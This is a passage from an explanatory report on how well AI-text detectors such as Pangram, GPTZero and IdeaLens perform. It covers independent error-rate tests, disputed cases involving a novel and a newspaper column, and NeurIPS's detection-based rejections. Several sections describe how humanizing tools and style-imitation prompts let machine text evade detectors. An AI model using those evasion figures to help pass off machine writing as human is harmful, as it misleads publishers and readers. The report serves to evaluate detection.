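| Fast-DetectGPT | 75.3% | 23.0% | 15% |

Pangram 4 is the best choice here for a publisher that wants few false accusations. One of IdeaLens's developers also worked on Pangram 4, so this comparison is not fully independent of the company.

A document-level detector is more useful when the rule concerns ideas. After a model rewrote or regenerated old human-written abstracts, IdeaLens flagged 8.2% of the results and Pangram 4 flagged 96.4%. The questionnaire detectors also let an author read the answers and dispute them.

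Using a general-purpose model to judge whether a text is machine-written is becoming a third option. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), frontier models seldom mistake fully human documents for machine writing. Their accuracy in identifying the source of both words and ideas correlates strongly with their general ability (0.94). In the same study, Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the human documents and 96.7% of the fully machine-written ones.

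### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Pangram itself reports even better figures in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), with a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. The report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which cannot come from the same scores on the same texts. A detector with those error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.9966, because at least 99.66% of machine texts score higher than nearly all human texts.

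Pangram's false positive rate was also low in another test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when machine-written text should have been absent. Pangram flagged two, while an open detector flagged 1,593. But the rate depends on the kind of text. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* that an earlier version had a rate of 0.02% on academic writing but 0.49% on poetry, and they warn of more false positives on lists, manuals and templated writing.

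Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and one open detector on 1,992 passages, from news and novels to restaurant reviews. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. It was the only detector that kept false positives to 0.5% without missing many machine texts. In their main comparison, they chose each detector's threshold to maximise the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate, so a user with a fixed threshold might see somewhat worse results. A research brief on the study, also called *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that GPTZero missed around half or more of the machine texts in most genres after a humanizing tool had altered them.

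Two tests from 2026 show the same contrast between ordinary and disguised text. Epoch AI gave three frontier models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran abstracts that Gemini had written or rewritten through the humanizing tool Undetectable AI.

| Test and detector | Human texts flagged | Ordinary machine texts missed | Disguised texts missed |
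|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI: GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% | 11% |
| Epoch AI: Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | under 1% | 18% |
| Karr and colleagues: Pangram | 0 of 306 | 3% | 97–99% |
| Karr and colleagues: GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 15–16% | 96% |

Imitation worked best in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% of the imitations overall and 48% of those by Gemini. The humanizing tool was far more effective at evading detection. That result is hard to reconcile with Pangram's claim, reported by The Decoder, that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 humanizing tools. Karr and colleagues tested an older version on texts of only about 200 words, but when Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on humanized abstracts from the same dataset, it flagged just 9%.

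Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of original abstracts from 2023–2025, ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Some of these abstracts may have been written with AI, so the flags are not necessarily errors. Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013–2015 in any of the four fields, so the style of theological writing alone is unlikely to explain theology's higher rate.

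### Experienced readers

People can also be very good detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that five readers who often used language models for writing misjudged only 1 of 300 articles when they decided by majority vote. A sample of 300 articles is too small to rule out an error rate of 1.5%. A single reader may also do worse than a panel, as Sadallah and colleagues' student did.

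Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can recognise machine text but consider them too slow for large volumes. A panel of expert readers is more practical as a second check on the few documents that a detector flags. The readers can give reasons that an author can answer. But if they and the detector react to the same stock phrases, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### A cancelled novel and a newspaper column

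Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette later took it on. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), readers had been complaining about its prose for months when the *New York Times* approached Hachette with evidence of AI use. Hachette cancelled the US edition in March 2026. Pangram had scored the book at 78% AI (Science and Technology Daily, *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗*, 2026). Ballard denies using AI to write it. She says an acquaintance hired to edit the self-published version had used AI (For Reading Addicts, *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims*, 2026).

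The score is good evidence that a language model affected the wording, which is consistent with Ballard's account. It is weak evidence of whether the model wrote the novel or only edited it. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the full article and 64% to 80% of those it only rewrote. A flag was at most 1.5 times as likely for a newly written abstract as for a rewritten one. These rates may differ for novels. The manuscript Ballard gave the editor would be far better evidence than any score.

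A score of 78% also doesn't mean that a machine wrote 78% of the words. Pangram divides a long text into segments, classifies each one and combines the results. According to Science and Technology Daily, the journal *Nature* tested an article by Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario wrote the draft, had AI polish it, and then had people edit it again. Pangram 4 scored it at 96% AI. *Nature* also found that the same passage could score differently alone and within the full article.

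In the second case, the author confirmed that the detector was right about AI use. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller on the US Treasury's purchases of its own bonds, and Pangram scored it at 100% AI. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* quotes Druckenmiller as replying, "of course I used AI". He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended the column as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

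Gigot's defence is about ideas, which Pangram does not assess. IdeaLens gave the column a 98.3% probability of machine ideas, above its threshold of 86.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote it. IdeaLens flagged 91% of fully machine-written documents, but also 24% of those that models wrote from a person's full outline with freedom to add to it. If the alternative to machine ideas is that Druckenmiller supplied such an outline, the flag raises the odds of machine ideas only about fourfold. An editor who has known his views for years could start from odds of nine to one against machine ideas and still believe, after the flag, that the argument was his. Drafts or chat logs would be stronger evidence, but Gigot offered none.

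The outcome also depended on the publication's rules. The same month, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the economist Ricardo Hausmann because AI had condensed a longer draft, which the newspaper's code forbids. According to a press report reposted by Jewish World Review, the *Journal* added no disclosure to Druckenmiller's column.

### A reason to ask questions, or enough to act on?

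Karr and colleagues argue that a detector's score should only prompt further inquiry. Their main reason is that detectors may penalize honest authors more than dishonest ones. An author who has a model improve a draft is likely to be flagged, while one who runs a fully machine-written text through a humanizing tool will probably escape detection. The contrast is real, but their "light" edits came from a prompt that asked Gemini to rewrite the text and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

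Detector developers also advise against relying on a score alone. Rajendhran and colleagues write that their detectors' predictions must not be treated as conclusive evidence of AI use on their own, and Pangram recommends looking at drafts, notes and revision histories. Questioning the writer can also help. Science and Technology Daily reports that, after a suspicious result, the American Association for Cancer Research questioned a peer reviewer, who admitted using AI.

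Other objections are out of date. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) calls detection unreliable, citing a 2023 test in which all 14 tools were less than 80% accurate and another in which detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native speakers. But in Rajendhran and colleagues' evaluation, Pangram 4 flagged fewer than 0.1% of 3,909 essays by English learners. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, the journalist Tim Requarth corrected an earlier criticism after consulting independent researchers, and he now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully machine-written text. Second-language writers still face a greater risk of being flagged if they use AI to translate or polish their work.

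The case for relying more on scores is partly about workload. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, required submissions to its position paper track to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers argued that there were too many suspicious papers to rely on authors' declarations, and that authors who use AI heavily should do the work of documenting it. They rejected 178 of 969 submissions with no ordinary right of appeal, and asked authors for evidence on another 123.

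The organisers tested Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or higher. They also reran it on the submissions using segments of about 100 words instead of the usual 250 to 350, which cut the share scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. They chose the shorter segments to be cautious, although these also made Pangram miss more machine text.

But the most important error for this policy is flagging an author who used AI only in permitted ways, and the organisers tested for that on ten passages. Pangram flagged none of them after permitted edits, but with so few passages, the true rate could be as high as 26% for each kind of edit. Requiring a high score across a whole paper makes this error less likely, but the organisers did not measure by how much. They also rejected 22 papers with scores as low as 50% because the authors had denied using AI or had not declared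 it. A denial is suspicious only if the score is right, so those authors had the strongest claim to an appeal.

A very high score from a well-tested detector can therefore justify returning a paper under a rule against machine prose, provided the author can appeal. The score alone cannot justify a finding of dishonesty, which also depends on what the author did and knew. A flag from an idea detector cannot yet justify a penalty, because there is still little evidence on mixed authorship.

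Anyone who acts on scores should decide in advance which uses of AI are forbidden and which score will trigger an inquiry, and apply both to every author. They should also record the detector's version, as companies can change their models without notice. Masrour and colleagues recommend removing headers and other extra formatting before running the detector, and using the original text file instead of a PDF. If the author has similar work from before 2022, they should test that too, because a detector that also flags the old work is probably reacting to the author's style.

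Investigators should then look for evidence that the score cannot provide. NeurIPS asked for a version history containing a draft from before the AI edits, the version immediately after them and the final paper, along with an analysis showing that the edits added no new substance. Many honest authors keep no such record, so an institution that plans to ask for one should tell authors before they start writing.
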